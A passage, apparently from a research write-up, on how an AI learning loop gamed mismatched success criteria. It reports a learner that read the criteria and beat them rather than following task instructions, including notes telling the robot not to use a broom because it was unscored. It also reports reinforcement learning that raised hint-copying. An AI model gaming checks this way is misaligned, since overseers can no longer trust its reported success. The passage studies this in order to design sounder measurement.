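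On 16 tasks, the criteria didn't match the instructions. In one, the robot was instructed to press red buttons a certain number of times and then a blue button to confirm, but the criteria required exactly two blue presses, at particular points in the sequence. The researchers rewrote the criteria for these tasks to match the instructions and scored the same attempts under both the original and the rewritten criteria.

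| Marked by | Learner read the criteria | Learner saw only pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| Original criteria | 51.6% | 27.8% |
| Criteria that match the instructions | 45.0% | 47.2% |

Access to the criteria had given one library a large lead, which disappeared once the marking followed the instructions. On the button task, that library went from 20 passes out of 20 to none, and the other went from none to 19. On a sweeping task, the notes included an instruction not to use the broom, because its use was not part of the criteria. On nine tasks whose criteria already matched the instructions, the two libraries did about equally well.

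The researchers wrote the new criteria themselves. The 25.9-point change in the lead has a 95% interval of 4.7 to 54.4 points. Some of the information the learner read was also legitimate and belonged in the instructions. Even so, all these results come from layouts the learner had never seen. Holding out tasks was not enough, because the new layouts were also scored with the original criteria.

The loop also had a rollback rule. Each round tested the new library on the same five layouts, and the system restored the best earlier version if the new one had at least two fewer successes. Each layout is worth 20 percentage points, so a drop of less than 40 points doesn't trigger a rollback. A stricter rule would react to more noise, since two batches run with the same empty library differed on at least 13% of attempts.

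A larger batch would make the rule more sensitive but wouldn't correct its standard of success. If a revision stopped pressing the blue button twice and followed the instructions instead, it would fail the original criteria, and the system would restore the worse version.

### Why some measures should stay out of the loop

When a model is trained to pass a check, passing can become poor evidence of success, even if the check never changes. In Moya and colleagues' digit task, 44% of accepted responses were correct before reinforcement learning and 2% afterwards, because the reward had made copied hints more common. The same can happen with an independent critic or a human-labelled test set if its scores become part of the reward.

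Even using a measure only to choose between versions biases it somewhat. Suppose developers test ten equally accurate critics, each on its own sample of 870 pairs, and install the one with the highest agreement. Chance alone would make that critic look about two percentage points better than it is, which is most of the three-point change the audit is meant to detect.

Some outside evidence should go into training, where it can help most, as the audits in the digit task did. Developers need to keep separate evidence for measurement, with different prompts and, where possible, different criteria. They also need to hide it from the policy, the critic and any automatic rollback rule. If they use a held-back set to choose a critic, they should measure that critic's accuracy on new pairs.
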